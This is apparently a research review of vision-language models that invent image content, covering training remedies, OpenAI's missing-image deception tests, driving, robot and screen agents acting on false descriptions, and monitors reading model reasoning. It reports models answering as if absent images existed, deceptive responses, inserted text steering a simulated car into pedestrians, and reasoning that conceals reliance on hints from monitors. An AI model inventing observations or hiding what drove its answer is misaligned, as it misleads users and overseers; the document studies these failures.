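1. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer.
2. The model receives the question and its own description, without the image, and answers again.
3. The first answer earns a reward if it is correct, and the description earns a separate one if the second answer is correct.

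This checks whether a description is sufficient, but not whether it is true. If the question is what colour a ripe banana is, the second run will probably answer "yellow" whatever the description contains. The reward therefore reflects the description's content only when the model can't answer from the question alone.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Vision-SR1 averaged 52.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7% for training on the same data with only an answer reward. Li and colleagues also measured a "language shortcut rate", the share of all questions that the model answered correctly but Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't answer from the model's description. They report that the description reward lowered the average rate from 10.1% to 9.8%, but the seven benchmark rates they list average 8.7% both with and without the reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the listed rates average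 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. The measure is also imprecise, since a model may have used a detail of the image but left it out of the description.

Miao and colleagues tried to stop one form of cheating, in which a model puts the answer straight into its caption. In their method, PRCO, one model alternates between writing a caption as the observer and answering the question as the solver. A separate language model checks each caption and cancels the observer's reward if the caption gives away the answer. For the first 40 of 200 training steps, the solver works without the image, because it otherwise tends to ignore the caption.

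PRCO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 42.5% to 49.6%, more than GRPO or DAPO did. GPT-5.1 classified the remaining errors on one maths benchmark, and perception errors had fallen by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. But the model reached 48.2% when Miao and colleagues stopped updating it on the captions, so training on them added only about 1.4 of the 7.2 points. The leak checker reads only the question and the caption, so it can't catch an invented measurement that happens to lead to the right answer.

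The evidence for changing the training questions is clearer. Ye and colleagues kept the ordinary answer reward and replaced a third of the training questions with questions about their plots, in which the model has to find a point before reading its coordinate. Accuracy on plots denser than any in training rose by 27.5 points, while training on ordinary questions alone lowered it by 1.0 point. The model trained on the mixture was slightly less accurate on ordinary questions (51.9%) than the model trained only on those (54.8%).

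The skill was fairly narrow, though. After longer training on plots alone, the share of pairs answered correctly on a separate test of finding named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, but scores for reading marked values and tables changed by at most 5.3 points.

### Teaching models to decline

None of these methods gives a model examples of what to do without a usable image. Ahmed and colleagues supply such examples in a two-stage method called TIDE. The first stage trains the projector to match a question with its own image among five candidates. The second trains a small add-on to the language model, using each question four times:

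- with the right image, where the target is the correct answer;
- with a blank image;
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray;
- with an image from a different domain, such as a document.

In the last three cases, the target is a sentence declining to answer. The loss gives the four cases equal weight:

$$L=\tfrac14\Bigl[-\log p(a\mid q,v)-\sum_{u}\log p(d_u\mid q,u)\Bigr]$$

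Here v is the right image, a is the answer, u runs over the three invalid images, and d<sub>u</sub> is the sentence that declines.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on 3,000 questions from ten domains and tested them on 1,000 others. They trained some models more than once, for a total of 15 runs, including four of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In this study, mirages include answers that treat a blank or wrong image as the right one. The models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and on 2.9% to 18.1% after.

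| Input | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Image from another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image from the same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Declined wrongly | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The third row is probably the most worrying for a hospital. If software attaches one patient's scan to a question about another patient, the model will often receive an image of the expected kind. Training can help when the scan doesn't show what the question asks about, but a model can't tell from the pixels alone that a suitable-looking scan belongs to someone else. People also found these cases difficult, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same domain, but only 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

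The share of questions wrongly declined varied a lot between runs. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% depending on the random seed. One run of InternVL3-8B cut the mirage rate to 2.9% but declined 44.3% of questions with the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and wrongly declined questions after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which reduced one model's wrongly declined questions from 29.2% to 10.0%. Its mirage rate on the same questions was then 10.3%.

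A separate detector can achieve a similar mirage rate without retraining the model. A filter based on SigLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, had a mirage rate of 6.0% and wrongly rejected 25.8% of valid images. The model trained with TIDE had the same mirage rate and wrongly declined 29.2% of valid images, but it answered more of the valid questions correctly (45.4% against 38.4%) because a filter can only discard answers.

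### Which examples teach a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second-stage add-on for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. The middle three columns give mirage rates.

| Training examples | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
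| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples (second row) raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also made the model answer almost every question about an invalid image. This should concern anyone who adapts a model to their own data. It may be partly because the model learned to give short answers. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed the original model to answer directly, without fine-tuning it, its overall mirage rate doubled from 44.7% to 89.9%. In a model trained with TIDE, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

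Learning to decline in one situation also transferred poorly to others. Training on blank images didn't help the model handle wrong ones, and training on unanswerable questions about valid images didn't teach it to check the image. Transfer between domains was much better. When the researchers left out one domain at a time, the mirage rate on the omitted domain averaged 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full recipe trained on all ten.

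The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. When it was used alone in this experiment, the mirage rate was 6.1%, about the same as in one run of the full recipe. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The proof that TIDE rules out ignoring the image applies to a different loss from the one used in the first stage. When Ahmed and colleagues trained with the loss from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

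There is little sign that learning to decline made the model use valid images more. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image, accuracy went from 56.2% before training to 56.7% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports treating declining and using valid images as separate aims.

### OpenAI's missing-image training

OpenAI trained a commercial model, GPT-5 Thinking, in a similar way. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI gave it tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, the developers removed important content, such as an image, from the user's request. In others, they disabled tools or made a programming job impossible.

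To test the result, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It classified 9% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3, its previous reasoning model. In a test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 Thinking and 61% for o3. The training probably contributed a lot to these drops, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish results for a version without this training. The chart test also closely resembles one of the training situations.

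The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later with GPT-5.2, gives these rates.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts missing, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts missing, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Deception in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a rule cannot report that the chart is missing. This explains why GPT-5.2 did much worse under strict rules than under lenient ones, but not why it was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. Strict rules also did not affect GPT-5.1, so a model can evidently learn to break the format when it has to. At the same time, deception in ordinary use fell, so an overall measure of honesty can improve while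 this fault gets worse.

### Why OpenAI and Stanford found such different rates

OpenAI's 9% and the mirage rates from Asadi and colleagues at Stanford measure different things in at least three respects, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The Stanford group found rates above 60% for every current model it tested, including 81% for GPT-5.1.

The first is what counts as a failure. Asadi and colleagues counted every response that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. OpenAI counted responses that it classified as deceptive, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's own reasoning or actions. If a model's private reasoning also treats the missing chart as real, its answer is a mirage but arguably not a deception. This probably accounts for only part of the gap, since OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive by the same method.

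The scoring may also explain some of the apparent jump from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1. The later system card describes the chart test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, which is a broader criterion. This criterion is also closer to the Stanford one, so GPT-5.1 offers the fairest comparison between the two groups, though the gap is still large, at 34% against 81%.

Most of the rest probably comes from the questions and prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content and then tested it on chart questions, while the Stanford questions covered a much wider range of images. If OpenAI's models learn to decline as unevenly as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did, a low rate in one situation is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Wording also matters a great deal, as the Stanford group found too. The output rules alone changed GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points.

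A company that builds on such a model therefore needs to measure the rate on its own prompts and images. Software that accepts only a number should also accept a code for "no image", so the model can follow the format and still decline. That would remove the conflict OpenAI describes, but GPT-5.2's 54% under lenient rules suggests many invented answers would remain.

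## Evidence from driving, robot and computer-screen agents

A vision-language model that invents a chart value gives its user one wrong number, but a model that controls a car, a robot arm or a computer can act on an invented detail and so change what happens next.

Such agents repeatedly receive an image, act, and receive a new image. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual setup for an agent that operates a computer, in which the model gets the user's instruction, the current screenshot, a few recent screenshots and actions, and relevant records from its memory. Many agents also keep the text they wrote at earlier steps, so a false description can keep influencing them long after they wrote it.

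An agent can fail by misreading the scene, by writing a description that isn't based on the scene, or by acting in a way that doesn't follow from its description. Tests that consist only of questions can't detect the third failure.

### A screenshot that never arrives

Suppose a user asks an agent to submit an expense form. The screen capture fails, but the software still sends its usual message that a screenshot is attached.

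1. The model writes that the form is complete and that there is a blue "Submit" button at the bottom right.
2. It outputs a click where such a button would usually be.
3. The computer carries out the click. Any point on the screen is a valid target, so no error appears, even if the click lands on empty space or on "Delete draft".
4. The agent's history now contains a description of the button and a record of the click. If the agent stops here, it reports that it has submitted the form.
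5. If it takes another screenshot and this one loads, the open form contradicts the history. The agent may notice, or it may conclude that the page is slow to update.

The description in this example is a mirage, but the click follows from it, so someone who checked only whether the action fitted the reasoning would find nothing wrong. If the agent then reports to another agent that handles payments, the second agent receives only a sentence, with no image to check it against.

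The example is hypothetical, because Asadi and colleagues tested question answering rather than agents. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 26.3% of the failures it examined in real screen-agent programs to evidence about the screen that was nonexistent, out of date or tied to the wrong target. In one case, AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 detected elements. The program raised an error, which revealed that the element did not exist. If the agent had chosen a wrong number below 66, it would have tapped a real element without raising an error.

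That 26.3% also includes faults in the software around the models, so it doesn't measure how often models invent screens. Another program, Clevrr-Computer, always told its model that the display was 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its true size, so even a model with perfect vision could click in the wrong place. *HalluClear* (2026) reports that ungrounded statements by screen agents often set off cascading failures, and that further training on 9,000 samples reduced such statements significantly. But the evidence on screen agents is thin, because there seem to be no published experiments that withhold a screenshot or substitute an old one and then count the wrong clicks.

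*RoboRAM* (2026), a robot study, comes closer to isolating how an outdated belief spreads. It tested robots on tasks with several steps, such as putting a lime in a basket, brushing a plate and placing it in a rack. Sometimes a person did a step for the robot or undid one. Robots that updated their record of progress only from their own actions carried on as if nothing had changed. For example, when someone had already moved the lime, they closed the gripper where it used to be.

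The RoboRAM system revises its record to match what the scene shows, and it recovered after disturbances. With the same weights but without the part that revises the record, it did about as well in undisturbed runs but almost always failed after a disturbance. Since the rest of the system was the same, the failures came from how the robot kept its record. The record isn't a written explanation, but an agent that relies on its own earlier text instead of a new screenshot could fail in the same way.

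### Driving questions with the cameras blacked out

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on DriveBench, a set of questions about street scenes. They damaged the camera images in 15 ways, including fog, motion blur and lost frames, and also replaced them with black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers together with their explanations. On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones.

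A judge that gives 73 points to an explanation of a black picture is not checking whether the explanation is based on the image. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem. The accuracies below are for questions about how an object is moving, where guessing among the three options would get about 33%.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
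| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with clean images. The first four models scored almost as well with black images as with clean ones, probably because the questions include the camera name and the object's coordinates, which are often enough to guess the answer. The last two fell below chance, which may mean that they sometimes declined to choose. On questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clean images, about the same as guessing (25%), so blacking out the images could hardly lower its score.

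The models had some information about the damage but seldom mentioned it unprompted. When the question mentioned the damage, most became less accurate, and some replied that they couldn't tell how the object was moving. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average.

The models Xie and colleagues tested gave faulty explanations, describing traffic that the pictures didn't show. None of the models drove a car, so we can't tell from these results what a car would have done. The models are also old by now.

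### Driving plans that ignore the images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models to plan a car's path and measured the plans themselves. They used about 50,000 samples from recordings of real driving, each with camera images and motion data in text form (the car's speed, recent path and route). Most versions of the model wrote out their reasoning before the plan. They removed different parts and tested each version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a simulator built on the recordings.

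| What the model had | Driving score (3 seconds) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data and written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| Images and motion data | 92.6 | 2.6% |
| Motion data only | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Images and written reasoning | 79.2 | 6.6% |

A model that received no images drove as well as one that received every input. Song and colleagues then replaced the full model's images with those of a contradictory scene, which left its score at 92.3. When they replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one, the score was 92.2.

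In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path. The written reasoning still fitted the images and supported a left turn, for instance, but the plan turned right. This contradiction appeared in every sample they inspected. The reasoning described the scene well, but the plan didn't depend on it.

The training data may have encouraged this. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasons after seeing the path the human driver took, but was told to write as if it were predicting the path. The model therefore learned from explanations of decisions someone else had already made.

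The test also made the images easy to ignore. A car's speed and recent path usually predict its next three seconds very well, and the other traffic in the simulator didn't react to the car. Without motion data, the model still scored 79.2, compared with 37.0 for the untrained model, so it may have learned to use the images when it had no shortcut. Song and colleagues didn't train a version without both images and motion data, which would have shown how much of that score came from the images.

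They conclude that written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan. Their results support this for the models they trained, but later work shows that it doesn't hold for every driving model.

### Replacing a driving model's reasons

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking a driving model's reasons. They measured how often the stated intention matched the car's change of speed, then replaced the reasons with other text to see whether the car behaved differently. All the driving took place in the CARLA simulator.

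A model called ORION had the highest agreement between its words and actions, at 74% to 100% depending on the situation. But this agreement was poor evidence that the reasons it gave affected its plans. When the researchers inserted a text that ORION had once written before braking, the distance it planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that text had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres). The text therefore influenced the plan, but apparently not through its meaning. ORION's words and actions probably agreed because both depended on the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns about this design, in which the reasoning and the path come from shared visual features.

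NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its stated intentions often did not match its changes of speed, but the content of its reasons had a large effect on its driving. On an empty road, inserting a warning about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than in matched runs.

The same model also produced a natural example of an invented description affecting action. On an empty suburban road, its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, and the model got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time. As in the expense form example, the model acted on a false description.

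Wrong text could also override what the cameras showed. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted a statement that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a parked car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time.

These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, so the simulator's images are unfamiliar to it and may make it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. They also credit reinforcement learning for the strong link, because the earlier Alpamayo-R1 reacted three to five times less. But they report that version 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) already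 included a training stage meant to align the model's outputs.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check using real recordings. They edited the reasons given by four models, including ORION and both Alpamayo models, and measured how much further the planned path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For ORION and a model called AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler mattered much more than changing its meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.64 metres on average. Both studies found that the meaning of the reasons matters for Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly at all for ORION.

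Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because that 0.64 metres is only 19% of the change caused by blanking the cameras. This comparison is too harsh, since changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move a car by a metre or two, while a model without camera input could plan almost any path.

Their comparison of words and steering is more worrying. AutoVLA ended on the side it had named in 187 of 202 cases, but Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, which is about chance. Road shape may explain some of the mismatches, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right. Even so, the word "left" in Alpamayo's reasoning would tell a reader very little about where the car was going.

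The same study contains one encouraging result. When the researchers erased the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again, the new reasoning no longer cited that object in the cases they checked, across three models. These reasons did depend on the images, although the new path sometimes did not match the new reasoning.

Karnik (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, raised the share of correct reasoning in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0% and found that such gains don't automatically carry over to driving behaviour. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, likewise found no significant correlation across models between how well they answer questions about what affects a car and how well they plan a suitable path when the scene changes. The comparison provides little evidence about the link within any one model, though.

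### Hazards in the text but not in the steering

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a second model to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, whether each step of its reasoning fits the previous one, and whether its planned path fits its reasons. They trained the driving model by rewarding it for passing these checks as well as for planning an accurate path.

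On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of the model's responses passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accuracy, but its path error was about 4% larger than that model's. Gemini judged the results, and the checking model was trained on Gemini's labels, so part of the gain may come from matching Gemini's judgments. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass every check and still compute its path in some other way.

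They then used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 real street scenes. The table lists how often each model responded properly.

| Model | In its reasons | In its path | In both, for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Trained for accuracy only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

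Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but that is about five scenes against three. The low numbers in the first column matter more. In over 80% of the scenes, the stated reasons didn't respond properly to the hazard, so most failures happened before it mattered whether the action followed the reasons. In some scenes the action didn't follow them either. With a cyclist in the road, one model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

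The painted hazards may look odd to models that have never trained on generated images, so the rates don't predict how often these models would miss a real fire or cyclist. The models also only planned a path from each scene and never had to respond to the results of following it.

### Robots that do the usual task

Robot-control models often take images and an instruction and output movements without writing any reasons. *When Vision Overrides Language* described how they can neglect the instruction when the scene is familiar.

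In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same, changed the instruction to name another object within reach, and recorded which object the robot went for.

| Setting | Model | Requested object | Usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

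A simple classifier could identify the requested object from the models' internal activity with high accuracy, so the instruction had reached the models but rarely controlled the arm. The failure was almost the same on physical robots as in simulation. This is the best evidence of this kind in the robot studies, though it covers only six real scenes.

The simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a popular set of tabletop exercises that makes this shortcut easy to learn. *ManipScope* (2026) found that in one part of LIBERO, the object to be grasped moves at most 1.9 centimetres between a task's starting positions. A robot could almost succeed there by repeating a memorised movement.

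Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that success dropped from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Their conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% where each scene suggested its own task, but from 98.0% to 11.7% on the part of LIBERO where ten tasks share one scene. Wulff (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that two of these models reacted strongly to wrong directions and empty instructions, but much less to mentions of objects that weren't there.

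*La-JEPA* (2026) reports a fault in the LIBERO-Plus test software, which added stray text to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 variants. Correcting this raised the score of one model built on a video generator by 19.3 points, but changed the scores of models built on vision-language models by at most 1.4. The fault therefore probably doesn't explain the drops that Fei and colleagues found in models built on vision-language models.

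Other robot failures start with errors in perception. In real-world trials with noisy, blurred or badly lit camera images, *RobustVLA* (2025) found that standard models often misjudged the edges of objects or how far a task had progressed.

### When a robot follows its written reasoning

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they move. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, DeepThinkVLA, on ten simulated tasks that share a scene, so the image alone didn't show which task to do. Giving the model an instruction that named the wrong object lowered its success rate. Then replacing its reasoning with the text it would have written for the correct instruction recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The success rate also fell when the instruction was right but the reasoning named the wrong object.

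The written reasoning therefore affected the robot's movements. A person could use it to correct the robot, but an invented object in the text could also send the arm to the wrong place. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong reasoning did the most harm when only language determined the goal. In a scene that suggests a single task, the robot may do that task regardless of its written reasoning.

Adding written reasoning doesn't reliably make robots better at their tasks, either. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that it helped only under two conditions. The reasons in the training examples had to be reliable and relevant to the action, and training had to use them to shape the model's internal representations without making it harder for the model to produce movements. Descriptions that matched the scene poorly were one reason such models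 failed to improve with scale.

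## Whether people, monitors and automatic checks can catch it

A false description of a screen or a road does less damage if something stops the system before it acts on the description. A person or a monitor (here, a second model) can read the explanation, or a program can test the picture itself. Researchers have measured how well each method works, but nearly always on question answering rather than on agents.

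### Readers who can't see the picture

People who are blind or have low vision often ask a model what a photo shows, and they can't check its explanation against the photo. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Believing without Seeing*. In one example, the photo shows a building with a clock, and the question is whether it is morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. The model answers "noon" and cites the clock and the shadows. The correct answer is "afternoon", but a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the model was wrong.

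He and colleagues propose two scores that could. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation's claims about the photo into yes-or-no questions and answers them from the photo. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer better than it supports the alternatives. A program hides the answer words in the explanation, and a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scores each option:

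$$\text{contrastiveness}=\frac{s(a_0)}{\sum_j s(a_j)}$$

Here s(a<sub>j</sub>) is the estimated probability that the explanation implies option a<sub>j</sub>, and a<sub>0</sub> is the model's answer. In the clock example, GPT-4o confirmed half of the claims, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation mentions the clock but not the time on it. It therefore supports "afternoon" (0.72) almost as well as "noon" (0.98), so contrastiveness was 0.57. The product of the two scores is 0.29.

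To find out whether the scores help, He and colleagues showed people a question with LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer and explanation, but not the photo. Participants judged whether the answer was correct or chose "unsure". The researchers used 100 questions from each of two datasets, and the model had answered half of them wrongly. Some participants saw no score, some saw a random score, and others saw one or both of the real scores or their product. Each version had 30 participants per dataset, who judged ten questions each. They earned 10 cents for each correct judgement and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

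The product of the two scores helped most. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photos, it raised readers' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, excluding "unsure" responses. False trust, the rate at which readers believed wrong answers, fell by 15.4 points, and the rate at which they rejected right answers fell by 5.3 points. Either score alone reduced false trust by only about 2 to 4 points. The trends were similar on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, but the study didn't test blind participants.

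Readers seem to have responded to the number without considering what it measured. The results barely changed when He and colleagues relabelled the same scores as the AI's confidence. A simpler aid might therefore work just as well, such as showing readers whether GPT-4o agreed with LLaVA. That would also have been informative, because GPT-4o answered 91.0% of 500 A-OKVQA questions correctly and LLaVA answered 69.6%. The researchers didn't compare their scores with this aid.

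Developers won't always have a much stronger model to check explanations, so it matters how well a model can check its own and how well a smaller model can check them. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations on A-OKVQA, average visual fidelity was only 0.085 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.181 when it checked LLaVA's. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B checked GPT-4o's explanations, the gap was 0.156. This is weak evidence that a different model may check explanations better than the model that wrote them, because GPT-4o made only about 45 errors on these questions.

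The individual checks were fairly reliable. Three experts reviewed 210 of the generated questions and found that 95.2% matched the explanation and the photo. They judged 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct.

However, a high visual fidelity score means only that an explanation is true of the photo. The score can catch a misread colour or an invented spot, but not an answer that came from a text prior and is supported by accurate visual reasons. It also requires the photo. If the upload failed, the checking model would have to answer questions about a missing image, which is when such models produce mirages.

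### When models settle on an answer

A monitor can read far more output than a person, but the reasoning it reads may have had little effect on the answer. If a model produces its answer at the start, everything it writes afterwards may only justify that answer.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* measured when this happens in 18 models, 12 ordinary and six built to reason at length. The researchers gave the models maths, physics and science questions with pictures and asked for at most five reasoning steps. After each step, they recorded the probability of each answer option. These probabilities usually diverged early. When a model ended up wrong, its wrong option tended to gain or keep a high probability as it reasoned, while the correct option became less likely. The researchers call this answer inertia.

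In one problem, two straight lines cross, angle 1 is 50°, and the question asks for angle 2. The diagram shows that the angles are opposite each other, so angle 2 is also 50°. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking both treated the angles as neighbours on a straight line and answered 130°. Neither went back to check the diagram. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had favoured 50° before it wrote anything, then switched to 130° after its first step. A monitor that read only the text would find a valid rule and correct arithmetic.

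Inertia is only part of the explanation, though. The table shows the researchers' counts of how often reasoning changed a first answer for the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 436 maths problems, presented either with full text or entirely inside the picture.

| Version | Problem | First answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
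| Ordinary | Full text | 272 | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 |
| Reasoning | Full text | 127 | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 |
| Ordinary | In the picture | 153 | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 |
| Reasoning | In the picture | 108 | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 |

Both versions corrected about half or more of their wrong first answers. On problems inside the picture, the reasoning version's first answer was right 108 times, while guessing among four options would get 109 right. Nearly all of its accuracy above chance must therefore have come from its reasoning.

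The term "early commitment" fits the model's behavior after the first few steps better than it fits the first answer. When the researchers removed the limit on reasoning length, the reasoning version settled on its final answer after a median of six steps when it was right, but only one when it was wrong. A monitor should therefore examine the opening steps most closely, because an early misreading of the picture can determine the rest of the reasoning.

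### Asking a monitor what drove the answer

The same researchers then tested whether a monitor could tell that text had influenced an answer. They used maths problems printed entirely inside the picture, so the model needed it to solve them. The only relevant text in the prompt was a hint that named a wrong answer. One version read "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is B." In the others, the user suggested the answer, a line of code revealed it, or the prompt claimed that the reader had bribed a staff member to get it.

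Each model answered each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The researchers kept only problems that the model got right in more than half of the runs without a hint. They measured the hint's total effect as

$$\text{TE}=P(\text{hinted answer}\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{hinted answer}\mid\text{no hint})$$

Suppose a model picks B in six of ten runs with the hint and in one of ten without it. The total effect is 0.5, so the hint accounts for at least five of the six B answers. The professor, user and bribe hints all shifted answers consistently, the professor hint more than the user hint. The line of code usually had too little effect to study when it was in the prompt, but it influenced answers when the researchers put it inside the picture. Subtle text in a screenshot may therefore influence an agent more than the same text in its instructions.

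The monitor, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, read the reasoning of four models and did two separate tasks. In hint detection, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the model. In modality attribution, it was not told about hints and judged whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

The score for each task is the share of hint-influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other answers that it clears. A perfect monitor gets 1, and one that guesses by coin flip gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The researchers also used the total effect to adjust the score for hinted answers that a model would have picked without the hint.

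The two ordinary models seldom mentioned the hint, which made its use hard to detect, but their short reasoning often revealed the problem in another way. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, found no matching option, and picked 90°, the hinted answer. The hint detector classified the response as ignoring the hint, but the modality monitor caught the failure because the answer didn't follow from the geometry.

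The two reasoning-trained models showed the opposite pattern. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking calculated the length of a line as 2√3 and got the same result with a second method. It then referred to the professor's choice of 6 and gave that as its answer. A monitor searching for a hint can find the line about the professor, but one that has to judge the whole trace finds many detailed statements about the diagram and very little about the text. The researchers report that it often misclassified such reasoning as a real reading of the image. In other traces, the models worked the hint into an otherwise coherent argument, with no obvious break between the geometry and the answer.

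This is a problem for overseers because they don't normally know what misleading text to look for. Knowing about the hint makes the job much easier. Without that knowledge, the reasoning-trained models were the hardest to judge, and these are the models developers are most likely to monitor. A better monitor may not solve this. Compared with the original monitor, InternVL3-38B was about as good at hint detection but worse at modality attribution. GPT-5.4-mini was about as good at modality attribution, but the researchers tested it with only one hint and two models.

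Some of the difference between the ordinary and reasoning-trained models may come from their base models, because both ordinary models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family and both reasoning-trained ones from the newer Qwen3-VL family. All the monitoring used math problems with diagrams, where a monitor can often check whether an answer follows from the steps. A monitor would have less to check in a description of a street or a skin lesion.

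The hints also make the task easier because they appear in the prompt. When a model answers "yellow" because bananas usually are, a monitor has no line in the prompt to connect with the answer, and the model may not mention the assumption. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models sometimes report biases they learned in training, but very unevenly.

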